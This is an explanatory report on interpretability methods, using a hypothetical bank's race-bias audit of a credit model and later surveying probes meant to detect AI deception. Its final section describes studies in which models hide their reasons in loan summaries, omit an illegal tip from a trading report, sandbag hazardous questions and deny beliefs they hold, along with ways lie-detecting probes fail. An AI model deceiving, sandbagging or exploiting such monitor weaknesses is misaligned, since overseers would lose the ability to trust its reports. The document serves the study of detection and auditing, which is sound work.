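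Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Their version of null-space projection had to remove 765 directions to eliminate fine-grained part-of-speech information, which lowered word prediction accuracy to 14.6%. Removing 765 random directions lowered it further, to 4.9%, so this evidence alone doesn't show that BERT used parts of speech.

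They then tried LEACE and mean projection, which each removed only 45 directions. Mean projection deletes the direction between each category's average and the average of all the others. With either method, a linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech still fell nearly to its baseline. Word prediction accuracy dropped to 71.0% with LEACE and 65.4% with mean projection, while removing 45 random directions barely affected it. So BERT uses part-of-speech information, but the original drop to 12.3% greatly exaggerated how much.

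Both studies also gave the correct labels back to the model after removing them. This should repair the damage if the removal took out only parts of speech. After the gentler removal methods, word prediction recovered to about 97%, which is higher than the original 94% because restoring the labels involves some retraining. A bank that tried this with race would have to check that the retraining had not taught its model a new way to use race.

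### Decodable in one place, used in another

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts black shapes on a grid. The model divides each image into patches and keeps activations for every patch and for a separate summary token, which produces the answer. They used activation patching to find out which activations affect the answer. They ran the model on two images, copied some activations from the first run into the same place in the second, and let the second run finish. If its answer moves towards the answer for the first image, the copied activations influence the output.

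In the middle layers, probes could not reliably read the total number of shapes from the activations for a patch containing a shape. Yet copying those activations from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the model's answer from one to two, although the patch showed the same shape in both images. In the final layers, probes read the count from the activations for these patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying them did not change the model's answer.

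The second result partly follows from the model's design. The model computes its answer from the summary token, so information that reaches the other patches too late to pass to that token cannot affect the output. Language models similarly compute the next word from the last token's activations. A probe that reads the applicant's name at the name's own tokens after the final layer is therefore reading activations that cannot affect the answer.

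The first result is a reason not to use probes to decide what to test. Elazar and colleagues write that a model cannot use information that a probe predicts only at chance, so they would skip the intervention. But probes on the middle-layer patches did poorly even though those patches could change the answer. The images were artificial and the study covers only one model, though one is enough for a counterexample.

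High probe accuracy doesn't show which layer matters most. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe scored 100% at all 32 layers of the model Chameleon-7B, but that intervening had its largest effect at layer 5.

A model can give a wrong answer even when its activations contain the right one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that set one key to "apple" and, after some filler text, another to "banana". After more filler, they asked for the first key's value. On trials where Qwen2.5-3B picked the wrong word, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. With longer filler or a harder version of the task, the figure was 12% to 39%.

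The model could do the task. In one setting it failed all 400 trials, then succeeded on 399 of them when the researchers restated the correct value at intervals near the question. It had failed because information it already had did not reach the output. So when a probe detects the right answer in a model that gave a wrong one, the model was not necessarily lying.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines one probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B with an AUROC of 0.98, even when the model is instructed to answer deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features. They ranked the features by how closely each feature lined up with the probe's direction, then separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to that feature. Only about 12%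 of the top features appeared in both rankings.

They then removed features and counted how many true-or-false answers flipped. Removing 16 features from both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model kept giving valid answers, so the flips did not come from a general breakdown.

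Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so the model did use what the probe read, although the study's title might suggest otherwise. The result was weaker for individual features, which can line up closely with a probe but have little effect on the output. The contrast between shared and probe-only features also shrank, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

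A probe can be accurate while reading directions that the model doesn't use, because probes are trained only for accuracy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the most influence on later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and the probes' directions became much more effective at changing the model's output.

### Removing too much or too little

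An ideal intervention on race would completely change how the activations encode race and leave everything else alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure how close real interventions come to this. They train new probes on examples that weren't used to build the intervention, then apply them to the altered activations.

Completeness, $C$, is how close the probe for the target property comes to the intended result. The other measure, $S$, is how little the probes for other properties change their predictions. Canby and colleagues call it selectivity, but it has nothing to do with control tasks. They combine the two into a reliability score, which is low if either measure is low:

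$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

Suppose the bank alters the activations for an applicant from group B to look like those for group A. A fresh probe then gives group A a probability of 0.90, so completeness is 0.90. Another probe's estimate of the chance that the applicant has a high income falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The largest possible shift was 0.70, so $S$ = 1 − 0.20 / 0.70 ≈ 0.71, and reliability is about 0.80. Even with reliability this high, if the model now approves the applicant less readily, the lower apparent income could be the reason.

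Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using sentences whose verb must agree with a singular or plural subject. In the final layer, null-space projection, which deletes the singular-plural distinction, scored 0.33 for completeness, 0.78 for selectivity and 0.46 for reliability. AlterRep, which uses the same kind of probes to swap singular for plural, scored 1.00, 0.72 and 0.83. No method was reliable at every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a newer method that beat AlterRep on nearly all the paper's tests.

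Swapping may do better because it has a clear target. "Boy" has the plural "boys", but no English noun is neither singular nor plural, so no real sentence produces the activations that deletion is meant to create. The checking probes were not trained on such activations, which may make deletion look less complete than it is. The bank has the same reason to prefer swapping, since it has applications under names from both groups but none under a name that doesn't indicate a group.

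Incomplete removal is especially misleading when the output stays the same, because the model may still be using what is left. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that removing a single probe direction could change a model's behaviour and still leave the target readable. As after adversarial training, only a newly trained probe can fairly test whether the target is still readable.

### Unnatural activations and backup routes

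An intervention can also put a model into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. In the example, all the natural activations for one category lie within a distance of 1 from a centre. Combining the horizontal position of a point at the far right edge with the vertical position of a point at the top gives a point 1.41 from the centre, which is outside the circle even though each coordinate is normal.

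Grant and colleagues examined three common kinds of intervention and found that all of them produced activations measurably different from natural ones. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But unusual activations can trigger normally inactive parts of a network, which may happen to produce the output the researchers expected. The experiment then seems to confirm a mechanism that the model never uses on real inputs. The risk grows with the size of the change, and some published experiments have multiplied a feature's strength by as much as 15. If the bank's model changed its decisions only under a change that large, the bank could fairly reply that no application would ever have this effect.

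The opposite error happens when a model relies on a component but gives the same output without it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, caused another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation in several model families, though it was usually incomplete, varied widely between prompts and sometimes overshot.

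*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most of this compensation comes from components that always counteract part of a signal, and not from a response to damage. When the signal disappears, they have nothing left to counteract. Suppose one component adds 10 points to an applicant's score and a later one always takes back 40% of whatever the first adds. Deleting the first component lowers the score by only 6 points, because the later component's 4-point subtraction disappears too.

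Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models on true-or-false questions, gradually varying the strength of a signal instead of deleting it. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 changed their contribution in proportion to its strength, and 52 of those counteracted it. A single deletion could not have revealed this pattern, because it covers only one change in strength.

In the bank's case, then, the model may rely on race more than a small effect from removing it suggests. If the model has a second route from the name to the decision, blocking only the first may change nothing.

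### The order of tests

The bank's staff should test the model from the outside first and then work inwards.

1. **Change the name on each application and nothing else.** If decisions change, the model uses something that the name conveys, and the later tests can show whether it is what the race probe reads. As a control, the staff should also swap names within each group, because a model may react to any new name.
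2. **Remove the race direction.** The staff should do this at every layer, as in concept scrubbing, and at every token that could carry the information. A new race probe should then fall to its baseline, while probes for income and debt should keep their accuracy. The controls are random directions, equal in number and matched for how much they alter the activations.
3. **Swap the race direction.** The staff give applications from group B the value typical of group A, and the reverse. They should try half strength as well as full strength, and stay within the range that real applications produce. Here they also need directions for other things that names convey, such as rarity or social class.

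*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that swapping in activations can show that they are sufficient to change a model's output, but not that the original output depended on them. Removing activations tests for that dependence, but can miss it if the model has another way to produce the same output.

Random directions are too weak a control on their own. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) examined a direction that predicts whether an AI agent will ask or act. In one model, changing this direction flipped 9 of 76 decisions and changing random directions flipped none, but changing a direction for style flipped all 76. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses two further controls that the bank could adopt: a direction learned from shuffled labels, and a random direction strong enough to disturb the model's unrelated answers as much as the tested direction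 does.

Suppose the staff swap the race direction in the 1,000 applications from group B, of which the model originally approved 570, and get these results:

| Direction changed | Refusals that became approvals | Approvals that became refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 36 | 6 |
| Name rarity | 7 | 6 |
| Random | 4 | 5 |

The race swap adds 30 approvals, which brings the total to 600, the same as for group A. The changes go mostly one way, and neither control has a similar effect. This would be good evidence that the model uses race. If changing name rarity had also added about 30 approvals, the staff could not tell whether the model was using race or name rarity.

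The 1,000 applications use only 20 names, so the margin of error has to account for the repeated names. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) has several conversations about each question, and handles this similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of single conversations. The bank should likewise resample names instead of single applications. If the race swap had added only 3 approvals, with a margin of 25 either way, the staff could not conclude that race does not affect the model's decisions, because an effect of 28 approvals would also fit the data.

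## Comparing internal evidence of bias with the model's decisions

The third claim is that the model's decisions are biased. A model may treat similar applicants alike even if researchers can reverse its decisions by making a large artificial change to its activations.

### Equal approvals, different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in a personal capacity, report this combination in a preliminary paper from May 2026. They gave Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 48 layers, 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one application had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name. The model had to answer A (approve) or B (deny).

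The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.995. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. If the pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 0.6 percentage points. The true margin is probably somewhat wider because the study used only 30 names, but a large gap on applications like these is unlikely.

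For each pair, Tripathy and Buckmann then subtracted the activation vector at the last token for the White name from the one for the Black name, and averaged these differences at each layer. The length of the average difference rose from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal and suppresses it just before answering.

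The difference grew between layers 24 and 46, but roughly in proportion to the activations. It was about 1% of their size at both layers.

### Reversing decisions by steering

To find out whether the model could act on the difference, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations, a technique called steering:

$$h' = h \pm \alpha\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference at the chosen layer, and $\alpha$ is the strength, which ranged from 5 to 40. Adding the difference moves an application towards the average for Black names, and subtracting it moves the application towards the average for White names.

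The steering experiment used 100 pairs of applications. Before steering, the model approved 32 applications with White names and 31 with Black names. At a strength of 40 in layers 18 to 24, steering towards the Black average turned nearly all of the 32 White-name approvals into denials. Steering in the earliest and latest layers had little effect. Steering in either direction rarely turned denials into approvals.

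Tripathy and Buckmann call this hidden bias asymmetric. But their discussion compares approved applications that have White names with denied applications that have Black names. These groups differ in the model's original decision as well as the direction of steering. The model denied nearly three-quarters of all applications, and many of those may have been far from approval under any name. Comparing the approved applications in both groups would be fairer.

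The pattern also varied by model. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering had its largest effect on applications with Black names. In Llama-3.1-8B, it produced no reliable reversals, because the model assigned less than half its probability to the two permitted answers at the layers where steering had an effect. All three models approved the two groups at similar rates, so the approval rates did not predict the steering results.

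As a placebo, the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of two White names or two Black names. The average difference was much smaller, and steering with it reversed far fewer approvals. They conclude that changing the name is not enough to explain the main result. The comparison would be more convincing if both differences had been scaled to the same length. Multiplying a smaller difference by the same number steers the model less strongly, and the researchers don't mention correcting for this. If both names in a pair come at random from the same list, their differences also tend to cancel out in the average, whatever the names convey.

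Length may also explain why a strength of 10 was enough to reverse every approval when the researchers took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24. They added it there because the model responds to steering at layer 24 but barely responds at late layers. They see the reversals as evidence that the late-layer difference still carries information relevant to the decision. But the difference is much longer at layer 46 than at layer 24, so the same strength gives a much larger push.

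### What the reversals prove

Steering at a strength of 1 would add the average difference that the names produce in the activations, which is about 1% of the activations' size. The weakest steering in the study was five times as strong. A strength of 40 changes the activations by about 40% of their size, far more than changing the name would.

The 1,500 pairs had already tested the racial difference at its natural strength, meaning the difference that swapping the name produces. The swap changed 22 decisions and did not clearly favour either group. The reversals therefore show that Gemma can respond to the racial difference when it is large enough, but not that it treated these applicants differently because of race. The bank's hypothetical race swap is better evidence about actual decisions because it kept the difference at its natural strength.

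Tripathy and Buckmann argue that a suppressed signal is still a risk. Approvals stay equal only while the later layers suppress the difference, and new instructions, further training or an update could change that after the model has passed its test. They suggest that regulators could require vendors to add demographic differences at the layers where decisions are most sensitive and show that outcomes do not change systematically. They also accept that demographic information may have legitimate uses and that removing it could make a model worse.

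This is a good argument for testing more varied applications and repeating the tests after every update. A pass-or-fail rule based on the proposal would need to limit how strong the steering can be, because strong enough steering could disrupt almost any model's decisions.

A model can also associate group membership with a trait that matters to the decision. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed a direction for expertise from sentences in which users describe themselves as experts or beginners. Mentioning a user's demographic group shifted the model's position along this direction, but not consistently. Gemma-2-2B gave higher expertise scores to users described as White or Black than to those described as Hispanic or Asian. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. Stating the user's occupation reduced the differences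 in two of the three models.

Fuentes and Mueller then had the models decide whether to hire candidates for an IT job, using 111 résumés with names that suggested race and gender. Steering along the expertise direction moved Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 49.6% up to 74.6% or down to 24.8%. Without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so an auditor who treated the score as the model's opinion of a candidate would often have predicted the wrong decision.

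### A steering audit in six steps

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turn steering into a complete audit. Applied to gender in a bank's credit model, the steps are:

1. Describe the setting. The bank uses the model to rate loan applicants as good or bad credit risks.
2. State the requirement. The ratings should not depend on gender.
3. Write test applications that leave gender out.
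4. Find the model's gender direction, using separate texts that range from masculine to feminine.
5. Steer each application along that direction and record the ratings.
6. Calculate the model's sensitivity and compare it with a limit.

In the fifth step, the auditor removes any gender signal already in the activations and then adds a chosen amount:

$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat{v} + \lambda v$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the unit vector in the gender direction, and $\rho$ is how far the activations lie along it, measured from the average for neutral texts. The vector $v$ points in the same direction but is rescaled so that values of $\lambda$ from −1 to 1 roughly cover the range from masculine to feminine that the model showed on sample texts. This rescaling keeps the steering strength closer to the model's natural range than Tripathy and Buckmann's steering does, although Cyberey and colleagues warn that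 the sample texts may not resemble the applications in a real audit.

The auditor runs the model at 11 values of $\lambda$ and fits a straight line to the outputs. The slope of the line is the sensitivity:

$$S = \frac{\text{change in output}}{\text{change in } \lambda}$$

If the average probability of a "bad" rating fell from 40% at $\lambda = -1$ to 30% at $\lambda = 1$, the sensitivity would be −10 / 2 = −5 percentage points. The model meets the requirement if $|S| \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest sensitivity the auditor would accept as negligible.

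Cyberey and colleagues tried the audit on four simulated tasks, using open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models rated 1,000 loan applicants, decided on university admissions, answered medical exam questions, and convicted or sentenced defendants when the only evidence was something the defendant had said. For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary tests that change the prompt. On admissions and medicine, most models showed differences of less than 1 percentage point with both steering and prompt changes, so steering does not produce signs of bias in every task.

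The methods disagreed more on the other two tasks. The table gives results in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts. A negative credit figure means the model rated men as bad risks more often than women. A positive conviction figure means it convicted Black speakers more often than White speakers.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, bad credit rating | Saul-7B, conviction |
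|---|---|---|
| Prompt states the gender or race | −0.69 | −14.70 |
| Prompt suggests it, by name (credit) or dialect (conviction) | −4.26 | 2.91 |
| Steering, first vector | −5.11 | 19.66 |
| Steering, second vector | −4.82 | 4.62 |

The credit figures of −0.69 and −5.11 do not necessarily conflict, because the first is a gap between groups and the second is the change per unit of $\lambda$. If stating an applicant's gender moved the activations by only about 0.14 on the $\lambda$ scale, a slope of 5.11 would produce a gap of about 0.7 points. To calculate the gap between real applicants from a steering score, an auditor also needs to know how far apart their activations lie on that scale.

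Saul-7B's results are harder to reconcile, and an audit can't report the model's racial bias as a single number. Cyberey and colleagues took its two race vectors from different datasets and layers, which they suggest explains the gap between 19.66 and 4.62. If the limit were 5 points, the model would fail the audit with one vector and pass with the other. When the prompt named the defendant's race, the model was less likely to convict Black defendants, the opposite of both steering results. It might convict more readily when someone's speech only suggests that they are Black, and overcorrect when the prompt says so. The researchers also found many sentences that the models associated with a different group than the dataset's label did.

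### Testing the audit itself

To check that steering detects real bias, Cyberey and colleagues removed any mention of gender from the credit task and added first names from US birth records. With names given only to girls or only to boys, Llama-3.1-8B's gap was −4.26 points, close to the steering result. For a finance model, stating the applicant's gender had produced a gap of 1.10, in the opposite direction from steering, but these names produced a gap of −1.84, in the same direction as steering.

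This is the best evidence for the method, because it confirms the steering result with ordinary applications. But when the researchers also included names that were at least 90% or at most 10% female, Llama's gap shrank to −1.26. Such names convey gender almost as clearly, so the names given to only one sex may also differ in some other way, such as how common they are. The experiment also shows that an auditor without access to the activations could have found the larger gap by choosing better names.

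In a second check, the researchers tested whether steering on gender affects how the models use other information. For each item in the application, they calculated a Sobol' index, which is the share of the variation in a model's ratings that the item explains by itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, credit history explained 33% without steering and 34% with it. Across the four models, steering changed the indices of the five most important items by at most 1 percentage point, while adding names changed them by up to 7 percentage points.

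The stable indices are reassuring, but the gender vector could still contain some general impression of financial risk. If it did, adding it would raise every applicant's risk rating by a similar amount, so the variation between applicants, and therefore the indices, would barely change. This is a concern because the first gender vector came from texts full of stereotyped traits.

### Correlations between internal and outcome measures

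Other researchers have compared bias inside many models with bias in what those models do. An early study, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020), found no general correlation between the two across hundreds of systems in English and Spanish. It used a standard test of bias in word vectors, which measures, for example, whether male words lie closer to career words and female words closer to family words. The researchers made sets of vectors more or less biased by this measure, then used them to build systems that either worked out whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech. For pronouns, they found a moderate correlation in systems using one type of word vector and none in systems using another.

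One reason was that the two measures often covered different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with an internal measure built from the same words as the outcome tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for pronouns, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Even when the internal score was zero, the pronoun systems had a gap of about 0.1 on the outcome measure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

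Results for early language models were also mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that some internal measures correlated strongly with the models' bias when predicting people's occupations from their biographies, while others correlated less strongly. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) found weak and inconsistent correlations, whether or not the models had received further training on the task.

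Probes did better, but only when they were run on the same data used to measure the model's decisions. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) used description length to measure how easily a probe could extract gender, and found that this correlated with many measures of outcome bias. In an example from *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022), the probe measurement accounted for 57% of the variation in outcome bias between models ($r^2 = 0.567$) when both measurements used the same biographies. When the probe was run on a different set of sentences, the figure fell to 2.5%. A bank that probes its model on invented applications may therefore learn little about the model's decisions on real ones.

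The closest recent comparison, *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026), uses the same prompts to measure a model's internal gender associations and its outputs. The researchers gave three models openings such as "My friend is a nurse", counted how often the continuation described a woman or a man, and measured where the activations for each opening lay along a gender direction. The professions furthest towards the female end were generally those for which the models most often described a woman. In Llama-3.1-8B, erasing the gender direction cut a measure of how differently the model treated the professions from 0.44 to 0.08, so the model was using that information.

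Bouchouchi and colleagues then trained the models further to reduce gender bias. Llama's score for "electrician" went from −0.90 to −0.17, where −1 means that every continuation describes a man, but the internal difference between professions shrank only slightly. The retrained model's bias fell from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading exercises but did not fall in bedtime stories. An auditor who tested only short completions would have missed the bias in the stories, but the remaining internal difference gave a reason to keep looking.

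Even closely matched measurements of a model's internal bias and its output bias can be only loosely related. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared gender stereotypes in the internal vectors and the outputs of LLaMA-2-7b-Chat and found a correlation of 0.55, so one accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. The internal measure can also suggest the opposite of the model's answer. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) used pictures in which a worker's gender was unclear. Some models' activations associated a florist or a nurse with women, but the models answered "male" when they had to choose.

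Even with these correlations, the bank could not replace its approval rates with a probe's score, because it would need those rates to learn how scores correspond to approval gaps for models and applications like its own.

### When the two kinds of evidence disagree

Weakening a model's awareness of race can make its decisions more biased. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) studied the words "black" and "white", which can refer to colours or racial groups. It argues that alignment can increase implicit bias by weakening this awareness, because a model that does not recognise race is less able to detect bias.

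The table gives the four possible combinations of internal evidence and decisions for the bank. The decisions must come from comparable applications. "Little found" means probes and interventions detected no clear sign of race or of its use.

| Inside the model | Decisions | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model responds to race | Differ between groups | A finding that race influenced the decisions, if a change of natural size accounts for the gap |
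| The model responds to race | Similar for both groups | No finding of bias on the tested applications, but a reason to try other names, cues and instructions, and to test again after each update |
| Little found | Differ between groups | A finding of unequal outcomes; the internal tests may have missed race, or something associated with it, such as a postcode, may explain the gap |
| Little found | Similar for both groups | The strongest support for a claim of fairness, limited to applications like those tested and to gaps large enough for the tests to detect |

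## Judging probes offered as evidence of alignment

The bank can check its race probe against applicants' self-reported race, but a developer checking a deception probe has no record of whether a model meant to deceive anyone. Researchers have to produce the labels themselves by giving models instructions or roles to play, or by training them to misbehave, and it can be unclear whether those models deceived anyone.

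### Falsehood, belief and intent

Suppose the bank also runs a chatbot, which tells a customer that a mortgage has no early repayment fee when it does have one. If a probe flags this answer, it may be detecting any of three things:

1. The statement is false. The chatbot may simply be mistaken, for instance because the bank introduced the fee after the model's training. A probe can't detect such a mistake unless something in the activations accompanies it, such as uncertainty.
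2. The model represents the statement as false. It gives the right answer in other conversations, but here it is following an instruction or playing a character.
3. The model intends to mislead. It denies the fee so that the customer will believe there is none.

Safety researchers worry most about intent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. The paper argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

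One difficulty is telling whether a model is deceiving strategically or acting out of habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which other researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may just have learned to criticise some nationalities. A discrimination claim might not depend on which is true, since nationality affected the summaries either way. But a deception probe should have flagged the summaries only if the model was hiding its reasons.

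Role-play is also ambiguous. In one test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. Other prompts may change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the identity. They suspect the prompt changed its belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" wasn't a lie.

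Some researchers avoid the question of intent by looking for statements that the model represents as false. Smith and colleagues suggest that a detector for these would also catch every case of strategic deception. That seems too optimistic, because a model can mislead people with true statements or by leaving something out.

### A deception probe with high scores

In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. They used pairs of prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest one. They inserted the same true fact as the model's reply to both prompts, and trained the probe to identify which instruction the model had received, using its activations during that fact. The training data therefore contained no lies, and the model had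 written none of the replies.

They tested the probe on replies that the model did write, in four settings:

| Setting | What counted as deceptive | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | A character with a reason to lie does so | 0.964 |
| Insider trading, report | A trading assistant omits an illegal tip from its report | 0.999 |
| Insider trading, follow-up | The assistant's manager asks about the tip, and it does not admit to it | 0.974 |
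| Sandbagging | The model follows an instruction to answer hazardous science questions wrongly | 0.983 |

To test the probe as an alarm, the researchers chose a cut-off that only 1% of replies to ordinary requests exceeded. At that cut-off, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. A second probe, trained on the role-play replies, did slightly better on the insider-trading reports but much worse at detecting sandbagging and at telling deceptive replies from ordinary ones.

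The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to ordinary requests. Honest replies in the four test settings scored much higher and often exceeded the cut-off, so the probe partly detects situations where deception is likely. It gave one of its highest scores to a character who honestly admitted that he had overstated his role in a project. When the researchers read the activations two layers later, the probe caught almost none of the deceptive insider-trading replies, although it still ranked them above honest ones fairly well.

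The AUROC figures also leave out replies that were hard to label, including 324 of the 1,329 insider-trading reports. GPT-4o, a separate language model that read only the transcripts, did about as well as the probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that their probes are promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) later found that the published code had set the probe's cut-off from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a reply by its average score over all tokens. When they set the cut-off from the averages instead, detection on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original cut-off must therefore have produced false alarms on more than 1% of ordinary replies.

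### When deception is rare

Even if a probe performs as well as originally reported, most of its alarms could be false. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 answers, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9%, would be correct.

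In general, if a share $p$ of answers is deceptive, $r$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

With the corrected detection rate of 73.2%, the share of flags that are right falls only from 9% to 7%. The false-alarm rate matters much more. At 95% detection, half the flags would be right only if the probe wrongly flagged no more than about 1 honest answer in 1,000.

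The probe could still save reviewers a great deal of work, since they would find 95 of the 100 deceptive answers by reading 1,094 answers instead of 100,000. The number of flags is much less useful as a measure of the model's honesty. A model that never deceived anyone would still produce about 1,000 flags, or 1,100 if the true false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead of 1%. So if a developer promised to hold back any model that exceeded a set rate of flags, whether a model was released could depend mostly on a small error in the false-alarm rate.

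Only 5 of the 98,906 answers that the probe doesn't flag would be deceptive if the probe catches 95% of the lies told in actual use. Tests on other kinds of lies give reason to doubt that it does.

### Larger models and harder lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, including a version of the Apollo probe, on 31 models ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Various prompts led the models to lie about trivia they knew. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.84. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

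The researchers then trained models to hide something and deny it. One model believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about themselves into French, it used feminine forms, which is evidence that it held the belief. There is no such evidence for many earlier models of this kind. One earlier model, which other researchers had trained to treat users as women, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time, so a denial from it might not be a lie.

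On the newly trained models, the Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, while its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe's scores still contained some information about lying, but a cut-off set on ordinary requests distinguished lies from honest answers barely better than chance. An auditor who saw only the AUROC would miss this failure.

Another probe, which read the model's activations as it answered "did you lie?", did somewhat better, at 0.65. The best detector, a language model that read the models' written reasoning, reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful among other auditing tools but can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They also warn against relying on a model's own account. When they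 asked the ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B whether it had a hidden objective, it answered yes, although nobody had trained it to hide anything.

A probe may also measure a model's obedience to its prompt rather than its honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions, first as themselves and then as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes distinguished the true answers from the false ones. But only the false answers followed a prompt describing a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When both answers followed the same character prompt, AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.862 to 0.438 for the Apollo probe and from 0.901 to 0.328 for the did-you-lie probe.

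In another test, von Klinski and colleagues asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)" and "[11]". On questions like this, the Apollo probe's AUROC was 0.170, so it usually rated the wrong answer in the right format as more honest. They then trained a new probe on data that included false answers that followed instructions, and it scored 0.976 when both answers shared a character prompt. Better training data can evidently remove a known confusion, but they expect that others remain. They also deliberately count role-played falsehoods as lies, so even a perfect score on their test wouldn't show that a probe detects intent.

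Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, covers a wider range of lies. They differ in subject, such as the model's own identity or a fact about the world, and in the model's reason for lying (*Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026). In the hardest set, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests have shown that it does know. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's standard probe for Llama has an AUROC of 0.12 on this set, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Checking only whether the reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, gives 0.916.

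To rule out such clues, the researchers compared replies that were all the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these replies were lies and 112 were honest. The researchers computed a direction from the difference between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer, using the same scripted denials after both. This direction separated lies from honest denials clearly in two of the four models and narrowly in a third.

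That is good evidence that activations can sometimes reveal what a reply's wording does not. But the direction detects whether the model has the answer, and a model might deny having it out of habit. Detection was also poor when Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of each dataset's honest answers. None of the six detectors they compared caught even half of the lies on any model.

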